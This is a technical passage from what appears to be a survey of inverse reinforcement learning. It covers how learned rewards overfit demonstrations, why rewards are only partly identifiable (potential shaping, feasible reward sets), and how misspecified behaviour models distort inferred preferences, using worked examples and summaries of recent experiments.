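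The theorem applies to reward classes built from policies, so it doesn't make IRL and cloning equivalent in general. A linear reward class with three features corresponds to the set of policies that are soft-optimal for some choice of the three weights. That set may be small but impossible to write down directly. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour conclude that, computation aside, IRL is preferable when a small reward class accounts for the expert but the policy is hard to parametrise. Cloning is preferable when a small policy class contains the expert but no reward in the reward class produces the same behaviour.

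The bound on log-probabilities also excludes policies that give any action zero probability. If the expert never took an action in a state she visited, the fitted reward for that action there is minus infinity, which an algorithm can approach but not reach.

A full table also contains many rewards that are not of the form $\beta\log p$. These make no difference to maximum likelihood, since each produces a policy whose logarithm is already in the table, but they can affect the min-max fit when transitions are random. Some changes to the reward raise the expected return of every policy by the same amount, so they leave behaviour unchanged. If the recorded trips happen to gain slightly more than this expected amount, scaling up the change lowers the min-max loss without limit. An unrestricted min-max fit is therefore sensitive to chance in the environment as well as in the expert's choices.

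The calculation of $V$ did not use the transition probabilities, so if the town closes a bridge, the soft-optimal policy for $\beta\log\hat p$ is still $\hat p$. A planner using this reward therefore sends the commuter towards the closed bridge as often as she used it before, which means the reward has no advantage over a copied policy. Other reward tables fit the sample equally well and would lead to different routes after the closure, but the likelihood can't be used to choose among them.

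### A table fitted to 500 choices

Suppose an expert faces 100 states with two actions, $a$ and $b$, and each choice ends the episode. In every state she takes $a$ with probability 0.7. With $\beta = 1$, the true reward difference between the actions is $\log(0.7/0.3) = 0.85$. We observe five choices in each state. The table's fitted difference is the logarithm of the ratio of the two counts:

| Times she took $a$, out of 5 | Expected number of states | Fitted difference |
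|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16.8 | $+\infty$ |
| 4 | 36.0 | 1.39 |
| 3 | 30.9 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 13.2 | −0.41 |
| 1 | 2.8 | −1.39 |
| 0 | 0.2 | $-\infty$ |

No possible count gives a fitted difference of 0.85. In about 17 states all five choices agree and the fitted difference is infinite. In about 16 states it has the wrong sign, so a planner using the table would favour $b$.

If we fit a single difference for all 100 states instead, its standard error is $1/\sqrt{500 \times 0.7 \times 0.3}$, or about 0.10. The same formula gives 0.98 for one state with five observations, which is larger than the difference. This figure understates the error because it ignores the infinite estimates.

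On the recorded choices, the table's average log-likelihood is about −0.49 per choice, better than the −0.61 for the expert's own policy. On new choices, its expected log-likelihood is minus infinity, because she will eventually take $b$ in a state where the table gives it zero probability. Capping the fitted differences at 3 raises this to −0.73, still worse than the −0.69 from tossing a coin. The shared parameter scores about −0.61 on both recorded and new choices.

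The shared parameter does so well because her preference is the same in every state. If her preference varied between states, the shared parameter would have an approximation error that more data could not reduce, whereas the table's estimation error would shrink to roughly 0.01 per choice with 50 observations in each state.

If there are also 50 states that she never visited, their table entries don't appear in the likelihood, so any values fit equally well. An algorithm that starts them at zero leaves them there and predicts 50% for each action. The shared parameter predicts 70% for $a$ in the new states too, which is right only if they resemble the old ones. In tasks with several steps, the reward in an unvisited state does affect the value of actions that lead there. But the data constrain only the total value of going there, not how that total divides among the rewards along the way.

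### Where the misfit comes from

The wrong signs and infinite differences come from the expert's random choices, and more visits to the same states would correct them. A deterministic expert doesn't cause this problem, because one visit to a state shows which action she always takes there. Her fitted rewards are still extreme, however, so extreme rewards don't prove overfitting. A soft-optimal policy takes an action with certainty only if that action's advantage is infinite, so even the shared parameter diverges if she always takes $a$.

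Unvisited states are a problem with either kind of expert, but often a worse one with a deterministic expert. If she always starts in the same state and the transitions are also deterministic, she repeats one trajectory, and demonstrations after the first add nothing. A soft-optimal expert gives every action some probability, so with enough data she visits every state she can reach. A change in the environment may still give access to states that neither expert could reach before.

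Recording the expert in several environments helps with both problems, but demonstrations are hard to collect. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut et al., 2026) first cycles through the available environments to get a reliable estimate, then chooses the ones that would most reduce the remaining uncertainty about the reward. The rate in its transfer guarantee doesn't depend on how many environments are available, and in experiments the method needed significantly fewer demonstrations.

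A learned reward can also fit accidental correlations between features and the expert's behaviour, which also occur when the expert is deterministic. Suppose a driver chooses between two roads at each of ten junctions, and an irrelevant feature favours one road or the other at random. The chance that the feature matches all ten of her choices, or none of them, is 1 in 512. With 20 such features, the chance that at least one explains her choices perfectly is 4%. With 1,000 features, it is 86%. More trips through the same ten junctions wouldn't reveal the mistake, but trips through new ones probably would.

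*Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations* (Ovinnikov, Bykovets and Buhmann, 2024) describes a related problem that arises when researchers pool recordings from several experts. Two couriers may both do the job well, though one prefers the canal path and the other prefers the park. If both sets of recordings are labelled "expert", being near the canal becomes correlated with expertise. A policy trained on the resulting reward may pursue such incidental features and fail when the environment changes, which Ovinnikov and colleagues call behavioural overfitting. More trips by the same two couriers would not remove the correlation, so the relevant sample size is the number of experts. Ovinnikov and colleagues propose a causal-invariance penalty to address the problem.

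They also show that leaving actions out of the reward can itself create a spurious correlation, because the unobserved action links the source of a recording to the states that follow. This is a drawback of the state-only rewards that transferred well in Fu and colleagues' experiments.

### Signs of overfitting in recent experiments

An overfitted reward function explains the demonstrations used to fit it better than it explains new ones. As a method fits those demonstrations more closely, the likelihood of held-out demonstrations eventually falls. Extreme reward values are another warning sign, except when the expert is nearly deterministic. A more demanding test is to freeze the reward, discard the policy learned alongside it, and train a new policy from scratch, preferably in an environment with different dynamics.

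Vaidheeswaran, Jayakody and colleagues (2026), in *Does Latent Context Help?*, applied several of these checks to 3,186 voyages by 202 cargo and tanker vessels in the Canadian Arctic. They divided the sea into 14,206 hexagonal cells and described each situation by 20 features covering ice and weather, position relative to the goal, and the vessel itself. No vessel appeared in both the training and the test data. They then froze each reward, trained a new agent on it, and measured how often the agent reached the destinations of held-out voyages:

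| Reward model | Held-out log-likelihood per decision | New agents reaching the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Random valid moves | −1.90 | 9% |
| Linear, shared by all vessels | −1.76 | 18% |
| Neural network, shared | −1.49 | 59% |
| Neural network with a context for each vessel | −1.62 | 59% |
| Shared network with a separate state-only reward | −1.43 | 81% |
| Earlier implementation of the context method | −1.29 | 35% |

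The shared network clearly improves on the linear reward, so any overfitting by the larger class is too small to cancel its advantage. The network also avoids extreme failures. The linear reward scores −5.04 on its worst test vessel, where the network scores −1.51.

The context model adds eight numbers per vessel, inferred from three of its voyages. It could match the shared network by ignoring them, so its lower held-out likelihood doesn't indicate that the class is too small. The model may have overfit to the training vessels, or it may have been harder to optimise. The context was also largely redundant, since a linear regression on it explained 63% of the variance in vessel characteristics that the reward already received as features.

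The earlier implementation has the best held-out likelihood of all the inferred rewards, but its frozen reward trains new agents unreliably. Their success rate had a standard deviation of 24 percentage points across three random seeds, and with one seed the new agent did about as well as random movement. The reward values had drifted to the order of 1,000. Adding a correction based on the learned value function raised the average success rate from 35% to 43%, so Vaidheeswaran and colleagues concluded that the reward contained a usable signal at a poor scale. The implementation's training objective also includes a term for direct imitation, and its likelihood is close to the −1.26 of plain cloning. A good likelihood can therefore reflect a well-copied policy even when the learned reward is of little use.

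The linear reward did badly on the retraining test for a different reason. Success rose to 38.5% during training and then fell to 17.5%, as agents learned to linger in high-reward waters without finishing the voyage. Small reward classes can therefore fail on retraining too. Yet the linear reward generated the most realistic complete routes, while routes decoded from the two main neural rewards were 12 to 14 times too long. The test kept the original dynamics, so it measures whether a reward can train a new policy, but not whether the reward transfers to a changed environment.

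Tran, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, did change the environment, and measured the effect of unvisited states directly. They simulated many agents with different rewards in the same world. They compared fitting each agent separately with writing every agent's log-probabilities as a combination of a few shared functions, so that agents who visit a state help to estimate the rewards of those who don't. Once the overall level of reward in each state is fixed, the reward is an affine function of the log-policy, so errors in the policy pass directly into the reward.

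In tests with 128 agents and 500 decisions each, pooling across agents produced inferred rewards that correlated with the true rewards at 0.88 in a driving task, 0.53 in a navigation task and 0.78 in a simulated recommender system. These correlations cover states that other agents had visited but the agent itself had not. A comparable method that fitted agents separately gave 0.74, 0.39 and 0.18. Outside an agent's own data, separate fits sometimes got the direction of the reward backwards.

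For the transfer test, they increasingly withheld each agent's favourite genre from the recommender's menus, which pushed agents into states they had rarely visited. For every additional 10 percentage points of time in unvisited states, two methods that fit agents separately lost 17.1 and 17.6 percentage points of normalised return. The pooled method showed no detectable loss, with an estimated change of +2.6 points (95% confidence interval −3.2 to 8.3).

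Another experiment tested the effect of coverage separately from the amount of data. In selected states, Tran and colleagues deleted observations from the agents who contributed most to one direction of preference. They deleted the same number in other states without this targeting. The additional error appeared mainly in the targeted direction, which means that extra data helps only if it comes from agents whose preferences differ in the relevant way. Fitting one reward to all agents worked poorly because it gained coverage by ignoring real differences between them. All these results come from synthetic environments, and only the recommender was suitable for the transfer test.

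Rawat and Rust explain why rewards from adversarial imitation are especially vulnerable to changed dynamics. The reward comes from a classifier, as in the method of Fu and colleagues, and the classifier's best possible output is

$$D^*(s,a) = \frac{d_E(s,a)}{d_E(s,a)+d_\pi(s,a)},$$

where $d_E$ and $d_\pi$ are the frequencies with which the expert and the learner visit each state-action pair. These frequencies depend on the transitions in the training environment, so a reward of $\log D^*$ does too. If the learner matches the expert perfectly, $D^*$ is one half everywhere and the reward no longer distinguishes between actions at all.

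Similar symptoms occur with language models. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained models on rewards inferred from expert reasoning and monitored their accuracy on held-out questions. The learned reward sometimes rose without a lasting gain in accuracy, more often when it scored the reasoning more densely. Denser scoring gives the reward more opportunities to fit incidental features of the text, although the mismatch could also come from unstable adversarial training.

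Rewards learned from human feedback have the same weakness. McKinney and colleagues (2023) found that these rewards can fail when used to train a new policy from a different random seed. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) ran this kind of test on hand-written rewards that its method had corrected using feedback. New policies were near-optimal in simulations of traffic control, glucose monitoring and a pandemic. In glucose monitoring, however, performance got worse when training ran for substantially more steps than it had during reward correction. A short retraining test can therefore miss errors that appear only with longer training.

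### The objection from large neural networks

In supervised learning, neural networks with far more parameters than training examples often predict new examples well, even though they could have fitted random labels. If reward networks behave the same way, the size of the class is a poor guide to overfitting. The copying result is compatible with this because it describes the best fit in an unrestricted class. A trained network is one particular fit and, unlike a table, usually gives similar rewards to similar states.

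Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) analyse very wide two-layer networks in *Understanding Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Overparameterization*. A sufficiently wide network behaves almost linearly around its random starting weights, which makes the fitting problem nearly concave in the reward's parameters. They prove that an algorithm alternating small updates to the policy and the reward approaches the best possible fit to the recorded demonstrations. The 500-choice table is also a best fit to its sample, so better optimisation doesn't by itself reduce estimation error.

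They also give a bound on the number of demonstrations needed to bring the expected log-likelihood within $\epsilon$ of the true reward's, with probability $1-\delta$:

$$n \ge \frac{2}{\epsilon^2 m^2(1-\gamma)^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta},$$

where $m$ is the width of the network. The requirement falls as the network grows. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, $\gamma = 0.99$ and 95% confidence, a network of 3,000 units would need less than one demonstration.

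The proof applies Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the gap between a sample average and its expectation, to the fitted reward. The inequality holds for a reward chosen before seeing the data. The gap can be far larger for a reward chosen because it fits the data well. The table, for example, scores −0.49 on its sample and minus infinity on new choices. A valid bound must cover every reward the fit could have selected. The proof's bound does not, so it is not evidence that wide reward networks generalise.

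The experiments are more persuasive. Zhang and colleagues trained reward networks with two hidden layers of 64 units on a single expert trajectory for each of four simulated robots. The policies scored 5,075 on Half-Cheetah, where the expert scored 5,098, and 4,920 on Ant, where the expert scored 5,926. Cloning from the same trajectory scored −2 on Half-Cheetah and 760 on Ant. A network with thousands of parameters can therefore support good imitation from very little data. This was partly because the learner could practise in the simulator and find its way back to situations like the expert's. The tests also took place in the environment where the expert had acted, so they don't show that the rewards would transfer to other environments.

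*Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025) tested a much larger model on unfamiliar tasks. The paper inferred a reward from 10,000 demonstrations by an expert language model in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores. A policy trained with that reward succeeded on 86.6% of 136 out-of-distribution tasks, compared with 63.4% for a model that imitated the same demonstrations directly. This is good evidence that a large learned reward can be useful beyond its training tasks, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward's size because the training procedure also differed.

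Work on human preferences suggests a possible reason why large reward models generalise. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove a counterpart of the copying result. If the reward and policy classes match, fitting a reward to preferences and then optimising a policy for it gives the same policy as fitting one directly by maximum likelihood. The proof assumes exact optimisation and no penalty for departing from a reference model. In practice, the two-stage procedure usually works better, even when both models use the same architecture.

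Swamy and colleagues tested several explanations on language models that summarise text, and found the least evidence against the explanation that judging an answer is often simpler than producing one. If this is right, training can find a simple reward within a large class, and the second stage only has to search among policies that are optimal for simple rewards. The parameter count would then overstate the effective size of the class. The explanation doesn't cover tasks where judging an answer is as hard as producing it. Even where it applies, a simple reward, such as one that favours the canal path, can still fit the data by accident.

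## Rewards that no amount of demonstration can tell apart

The right additional recordings can rule out a wrong reward that fits the data by accident, but no recording can rule out one that produces exactly the same behaviour as the true reward. In the example with 100 states and 500 choices, enough data would fix the reward difference between the two actions at 0.85 in every state. It would not determine whether the rewards are 0.85 and 0 or 100.85 and 100, because adding the same amount to both leaves the choice unchanged. This ambiguity remains even when the observer knows the expert's whole policy. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat it as a basic limit of IRL, distinct from the problem of a wrong behaviour model.

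### Constant rewards and potential shaping

Ambiguity is worst when the observer assumes the expert is perfectly optimal, because any constant reward, such as zero everywhere, then fits whatever the expert does. Under the soft-optimal model, actions with equal values are equally likely, so a constant reward fits only an expert who acts at random. A subtler ambiguity remains, which Ng, Harada and Russell described in 1999 as *potential shaping*.

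Take any function $\Phi$ that assigns a number, the potential, to each state, and change the reward to

$$r'(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi(s')] - \Phi(s).$$

Along a trajectory, the added terms cancel in pairs on average, leaving only $-\Phi(s_0)$. Every policy's return from a given starting state therefore shifts by the same amount, so the ranking of policies doesn't change.

Suppose a commuter starts on one side of a river (state 1), crosses a footbridge to the other side (state 2), and walks on to her office (state 3), where the trip ends. In states 1 and 2 she can go or wait. Her true reward is 10 for walking into the office and 0 for everything else, and $\gamma = 0.9$. We choose the potentials $\Phi(1)=9$, $\Phi(2)=10$ and $\Phi(3)=0$:

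| State and action | Next state | True reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, go | 2 | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 9 = 0 |
| 1, wait | 1 | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 9 − 9 = −0.9 |
| 2, go | 3 | 10 | 10 + 0.9 × 0 − 10 = 0 |
| 2, wait | 2 | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1 |

Under the true reward, going at once is worth 9 in state 1 and 10 in state 2, while waiting a step first is worth 8.1 and 9. Under the shaped reward, going at once is worth 0 in both states, while waiting first is worth −0.9 in state 1 and −1 in state 2. In each state, the gap between the two actions is the same under both rewards, so the optimal policy is the same. The soft-optimal policy is also unchanged, because shaping lowers the soft value of every action in state $s$ by $\Phi(s)$. Yet the true reward describes someone who wants to reach her office, and the shaped one describes someone who dislikes standing still and has no interest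 in the office.

Suppose the footbridge closes. Going in state 1 now leaves the commuter where she is, but if she waits, a new ferry takes her to state 2. Under the true reward she should wait for the ferry, which is worth 9. Under the shaped reward, waiting earns −0.9 and walking up to the closed bridge earns 0, so a planner keeps walking up to the bridge forever and never earns any true reward.

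This ambiguity is harmless for imitating a soft-optimal expert in the original environment, because every reward that fits the expert exactly has the same soft-optimal policy. This isn't true of strict optimality, where every policy is optimal under a constant reward, so an agent that plans with one may do anything. Ambiguity becomes serious when the dynamics change, or when the aim is to learn what the expert wants, which is the use Skalse and Abate mainly have in mind. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) connects the problem to the Lucas critique in economics, which holds that patterns fitted under one economic policy may not hold under another because people adjust their decisions.

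Ng, Harada and Russell proved that shaping is harmless in every environment if the reward can also depend on the next state. The shaping term then changes with the dynamics, so walking up to the closed bridge would earn 0.9 × 9 − 9 = −0.9, and taking the ferry would earn 0. The reward in the table fails because its numbers were computed from the old next states. A learner can't avoid the problem just by adding the next state to the reward's inputs, because the old recordings contain no case of trying to go and staying put, so they give no evidence about what reward that should earn.

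### The feasible reward set

The *feasible reward set* contains all rewards under which the expert's policy is optimal in the given environment. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use an explicit description of it for tasks with a fixed number of steps. With discounting, the description becomes

$$r(s,a) = -A(s,a)\,\mathbb{1}[\pi_E(a\mid s)=0] \;+\; V(s) - \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s').$$

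The first term penalises actions that the expert never takes. The penalty $A(s,a)$ can be any non-negative number, because a perfectly optimal expert's behaviour doesn't reveal how bad the rejected actions are. The remaining terms are potential shaping with $\Phi = -V$, where $V$ can be any function of the state.

In the footbridge example, the values $V = (9, 10, 0)$ and waiting penalties of 0.9 and 1 give the true reward. Setting $V$ to zero and keeping the penalties gives the shaped reward, and setting the penalties to zero as well gives the constant reward 0. More samples make an estimate of the feasible set more accurate, at a rate that Metelli and colleagues bound, but they don't make the true set smaller.

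For a soft-optimal expert, Cao and colleagues prove that the possible rewards are exactly

$$r(s,a) = \beta\log\pi_E(a\mid s) + V(s) - \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s').$$

The expert's action frequencies now determine the penalties, if the behaviour model and $\beta$ are right. The function $V$ is still arbitrary, which leaves one free number per state. With 100 states and two actions, a table has 200 entries, and the policy fixes only 100 of them. Setting $V$ to zero gives $\beta\log\pi_E$, the reward that copies the expert's policy.

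Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour extend this result to continuous states and actions. They show that, for fixed dynamics, two rewards produce the same soft-optimal trajectories exactly when they differ only by potential shaping, ignoring any differences at state-action pairs that never occur.

### How the size of the class matters

A learner can return only the feasible rewards that belong to its reward class. A full table includes all of them, while a small class may contain just one. If the only feature in the footbridge class is arrival at the office, the soft-optimal policy determines that feature's weight, and the shaped reward isn't in the class.

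Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give an exact test for linear classes. The weights are identifiable if every change to them alters the soft-optimal distribution over trajectories. A direction of change $\xi$ leaves that distribution untouched exactly when $H(\theta)\,\xi = 0$, where

$$H(\theta) = \frac{1}{\beta}\sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[A_\phi(s_t,a_t)\,A_\phi(s_t,a_t)^\top\right]$$

is the curvature of the min-max loss. The vector $A_\phi(s,a)$ measures how much taking action $a$ changes the expected future total of each feature, compared with the policy's average from that state. A combination of features is therefore unidentifiable if none of the expert's choices affect its expected total. If every route to the office crosses the same toll bridge once, the expert's behaviour is the same whatever weight she puts on tolls.

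The unidentifiable directions are the same for all $\theta$, and $H$ doesn't depend on the demonstrations. A designer who knows the dynamics can therefore run the test at any weights before collecting demonstrations.

Passing the test guarantees a unique answer with unlimited data, but two rewards can still be hard to tell apart from limited data. Suppose the footbridge class has two features, arriving and waiting, and $\beta = 1$. A commuter with an arrival bonus of 10 and no dislike of waiting goes with probability 0.627 in state 1 and 0.648 in state 2. With no arrival bonus and a waiting cost of 1, the probabilities are 0.661 and 0.648. The weights are identifiable, but the difference in state 1 reaches two standard errors only after about 800 recorded decisions there. With fewer, the observer's estimation error looks much like ambiguity.

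Restricting the class of rewards can also make the inferred rewards sensitive to small errors. Metelli and colleagues prove that a small error in the estimated transitions moves the unrestricted feasible set only slightly, but that this stability can fail under common restrictions, including state-only rewards. Suppose the expert chooses an action that leads to state $x$ with probability 0.51 and otherwise to $y$, over an alternative that leads to each with probability 0.5. A state-only reward must then value $x$ at least as highly as $y$. If the observer wrongly estimates the 0.51 as 0.49, the inferred preference reverses, and this happens however close the two numbers are to 0.5. Without the restriction, a small bonus for the chosen action can prevent the reversal. If the restriction requires the expert's action to beat the alternatives by a fixed margin, a small error can leave no feasible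 reward.

A unique answer is therefore only as trustworthy as the restriction that produced it. When travel time was the only feature, the weight inferred for the driver who avoids a school was unique but had the wrong sign. Demonstrations can refute a restriction if no reward in the class fits them, but they can't confirm it, because rewards outside the class predict the same behaviour equally well. Support for a restriction has to come from elsewhere, as it did for state-only rewards in Fu and colleagues' 16-state environments. If a designer chooses state-only rewards for convenience, the unique result rests on an unsupported assumption.

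Cao and colleagues found the condition under which one expert's behaviour identifies a state-only reward, if such a reward exists. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) shows that the same condition determines whether two experts with different discount factors identify an unrestricted reward $r(s,a)$ in the same environment. Assuming a state-only reward can therefore replace a second expert.

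### Demonstrations from other environments

Real data from a second setting are better than an assumption. If two soft-optimal experts share a reward but face different dynamics or discount the future differently, both of their policies must be consistent with it:

$$\beta\log\pi_1 + V_1 - \gamma_1 P_1V_1 \;=\; \beta\log\pi_2 + V_2 - \gamma_2P_2V_2.$$

Each state-action pair gives one such equation, and the unknowns are the two values $V_1(s)$ and $V_2(s)$ in each state. Cao and colleagues proved that sufficiently different settings determine the reward up to an added constant, but their condition was hard to check. Rolland and colleagues replaced it with a rank test. With $S$ states, the matrix that multiplies the unknowns must have rank $2S-1$, which leaves only one degree of freedom. The matrix contains only transition probabilities and discount factors, so an observer can check in advance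 whether a second environment would be enough to determine the reward up to a constant. Rolland and colleagues warn that small errors in estimated transitions can easily change the rank, and they derive a separate condition for that case. They also extend the test to linear reward classes, where having fewer features makes the reward easier to identify.

In the footbridge example, recordings made after the ferry opens rule out the shaped reward, because the commuter is more likely to wait for the ferry than to walk up to the closed bridge. But they can't distinguish a bonus of 10 for arriving from a penalty of 1 for every step before arrival. These two rewards produce the same behaviour both before and after the closure, because a penalty of 1 per step forever has a discounted total of 10 when $\gamma = 0.9$. Recordings of a second commuter with the same reward but a different discount factor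 would distinguish them, because that total would no longer be 10.

Some ambiguity remains no matter how many experts are observed. Rolland and colleagues prove that the reward is never identifiable if part of the state evolves independently of everything else, including the expert's actions. For example, a commuter can't control the weather, so a reward bonus for rainy days has no effect on her choices. It would have no effect in a new town either, as long as she can't control the weather there. A reward can therefore transfer to a new environment without being fully identified, and Rolland and colleagues give a condition under which any reward compatible with two experts leads to optimal behaviour in a third environment.

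Choosing the environments also helps tell rewards apart. Amin and Singh (2016) prove in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a learner who can impose any transition probabilities on a fixed set of states and actions can recover the reward as fully as is theoretically possible, with the number of experiments growing only logarithmically. When the learner must pick from a fixed list of environments, a greedy strategy is close to the best possible. Researchers who study people rarely have that much control; an economist, for example, can't rearrange a city's roads to study its commuters.

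### Imperfect demonstrators

Demonstrators who make mistakes can also narrow the set of possible rewards, if we know roughly how much their mistakes reduce their return. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) replaces the behaviour model with a declared bound $\epsilon_k$ on how far each demonstrator $k$'s return falls below the best possible. The method keeps only the rewards that satisfy every bound.

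Such data are informative because imperfect demonstrators take actions that an optimal expert avoids. Suppose a second commuter waits once on the riverbank before crossing, and we know that this lowers her total reward by at most 1. The penalty for waiting there is then at most 1, whereas an optimal commuter's behaviour would not constrain it at all.

Kim and colleagues also work out when a new demonstrator is certain to shrink the set of compatible rewards. They scale rewards to be non-negative and sum to 1. Suppose earlier demonstrators visited $m$ state-action pairs in total, and the new one spends a share $\alpha$ of her discounted time on other pairs. A reward of $1/m$ on each old pair and zero elsewhere makes all the earlier demonstrators optimal, but the new one falls $\alpha/m$ short of optimal under it. If her declared bound on that shortfall is smaller than $\alpha/m$, this reward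 is ruled out. They also prove that, with enough coverage, the remaining rewards all make the truly optimal policy nearly optimal, even if no demonstrator comes close to it.

They tested this on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals, where each demonstrator knew how to use only one portal. They measured how far the truly optimal policy's return under the learned reward fell short of the best possible return under that reward. As the number of demonstrators rose from one to 20, the shortfall fell from 0.389 to 0.043. For a maximum-entropy method it hardly changed, from 0.564 to 0.550, because that method fits the pooled data and most demonstrators ignore any given portal.

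These numbers need some care, because a constant reward would score a perfect zero on this measure. Constant rewards also satisfy every bound, since no policy does worse than another under them. Kim and colleagues therefore add a rule that picks the feasible reward that most favours the demonstrators over a much worse baseline policy, and part of the success is due to this rule.

A second experiment avoids the problem with the measure. In it, a small language model learned to score sequences of calls to arithmetic tools from up to five demonstrators, who each knew one tool. The model then compared correct sequences with nearly correct ones, a test on which a constant reward scores 0.5. The paper's method scored 0.637 with one demonstrator and 0.752 with five, while the maximum-entropy method averaged 0.323.

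The main practical difficulty is obtaining the bounds. If a bound is too tight, it excludes the true reward. When the bounds are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them while monitoring performance on validation data.

### Averaging over the remaining rewards

An agent in a new environment has to act even if several rewards remain and no more data are available. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) compares three approaches. Most methods pick one feasible reward arbitrarily, which works well only if that reward is a good one. A cautious method minimises the largest loss across the feasible rewards, but this can be too conservative and is generally hard to compute. Lazzati and Metelli prefer to minimise the average loss. Because a policy's return is linear in the reward,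 this is equivalent to planning with the average reward, which they call the *centroid*.

The average depends on how one weights the rewards. The feasible set is unbounded, so some limit is necessary. Lazzati and Metelli prove that giving equal weight to all rewards with entries between −1 and 1 makes some expert policies more probable than others. They instead limit the size of the value and advantage functions, which gives every deterministic policy the same weight. For soft-optimal experts, the weights are equal among policies that take every action with at least some minimum probability.

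For a perfectly optimal, deterministic expert, the centroid is then 1 for the expert's action and 0 for the others in each state she visits. For a soft-optimal expert who visits every state, the centroid is the copying reward, $\log\pi_E(a\mid s)$, up to scale, because the limits on $V$ are symmetric around zero and the shaping terms average out.

Planning with the centroid is optimal under the expert's true reward in the original environment if the behaviour model is correct. In a changed environment, the results depend on whether repeating the expert's actions still makes sense. Lazzati and Metelli tested the method on a 10-by-10 grid after reversing the effect of every movement, so that an attempt to move left moved the agent right. The resulting policies mostly repeated the expert's actions in the states she had visited. Lazzati and Metelli also note that the equal weighting of policies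 may not hold in the new environment.

In the footbridge example, the centroid for a perfectly optimal commuter is 1 for going and 0 for waiting. Once the bridge closes, an agent that plans with this centroid ignores the ferry and keeps walking up to the barrier, as it would with the shaped reward.

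## The assumed model of the expert's behaviour as part of the class

The results on ambiguity assume that the observer knows how the expert turns a reward into behaviour, but usually the observer has to guess that too. An IRL method therefore searches over pairs $(p, r)$ of a behaviour model and a reward. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call $p$ a *planner*, a function that takes a reward and returns a policy. The planner therefore contains all of a person's skill, habits and biases. A pair fits the expert if $p(r) = \pi_E$.

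Most methods fix one planner $p_0$ and vary only the reward. The joint class of planner-reward pairs is then small even if the reward class is a full table, and it can exclude the expert's true pair even if the reward class contains the expert's reward.

Three planners are standard. The simplest is perfectly optimal. The Boltzmann planner chooses actions with probability proportional to $\exp(Q^*(s,a)/\beta)$, where $Q^*(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting perfectly afterwards. The maximum causal entropy planner produces the soft-optimal policy, whose action values also account for noise in later choices and include a bonus for it.

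The Boltzmann and soft-optimal models agree on a single choice but can differ over several steps. Suppose road A leads to one street worth 2 and road B leads to ten streets worth 1 each, with $\beta = 1$ and no discounting. A Boltzmann driver takes A 73% of the time. A soft-optimal driver takes B 79% of the time, because having ten options adds $\log 10 \approx 2.3$ to B's value. An observer who watches the Boltzmann driver but assumes soft-optimality concludes that A's street is worth 3.3 more than each of B's, when the true difference is 1.

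Economists get the same choice probabilities as the soft-optimal model from another planner. As Rawat and Rust explain, their agent always picks the best option, and her choices look random only because the observer doesn't see everything she sees. If a commuter takes the slower road on 12% of days, those days are noise under the soft-optimal model but good decisions made for unrecorded reasons under the economists' model. Both models fit equally well, but an assistant should have talked her out of the slower road only if the soft-optimal model is right.

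### A short-sighted walker

Suppose a walker can stop at a café one step away, worth 1 to her, or go on to a park five steps away, worth 3. With $\beta = 1$ and a discount factor $\gamma$, the log-odds that she chooses the park are $\gamma^5\theta - \gamma$, where $\theta$ is the park's reward. The observer knows the café's reward, assumes $\gamma = 0.95$, and estimates $\theta$ from many walks:

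| Her actual discount factor | Share of walks to the park | Inferred reward of the park |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 80% | 3.00 |
| 0.94 | 78% | 2.86 |
| 0.9 | 71% | 2.35 |
| 0.8 | 55% | 1.46 |
| 0.7 | 45% | 0.97 |

In the last row, the observer mistakes her impatience for a preference and concludes that she likes the café better than the park. As with the driver who avoids a school, the fitted reward reproduces her choices exactly, so more walks of the same kind wouldn't reveal the mistake. A patient robot that plans for her with this reward would always stop at the café.

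Varying the delay reveals the error. If the park and the café are both one step away, the impatient walker chooses the park 80% of the time, while the fitted reward predicts 49%. The observer could then estimate the discount factor along with the reward. Two pairs of discount factor and park reward fit both choices: the true one, with $\gamma = 0.7$ and a park worth 3, and another with $\gamma \approx 0.2$ and a park worth about 8. A third choice, with the park two steps away, distinguishes them, because the true pair predicts 68% and the other predicts 53%. Joint inference works here because the discount factor is the planner's only unknown parameter and the recordings vary the delay, whose effect depends on it.

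### Any reward fits if the planner is free

Armstrong and Mindermann consider what happens without such limits on the planner. They assume that the observer already knows the expert's entire policy, so there is no estimation error. For any policy $\pi$, there is a planner that returns $\pi$ whatever reward it receives. Every reward fits the expert's behaviour when paired with this planner, so the behaviour doesn't rule out any reward.

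Armstrong and Mindermann apply a result by Everitt and colleagues (2017) on corrupted rewards to an agent that acts on the inferred reward. Whatever policy the agent adopts, the expert's behaviour can't rule out a reward under which the agent's regret is at least half of the worst possible.

Recordings from other environments can remove much of the ambiguity due to potential shaping, but they don't help here. We can treat the environment as part of the state, which turns the expert's behaviour across all environments into one large policy. A planner that always returns this policy is again compatible with every reward.

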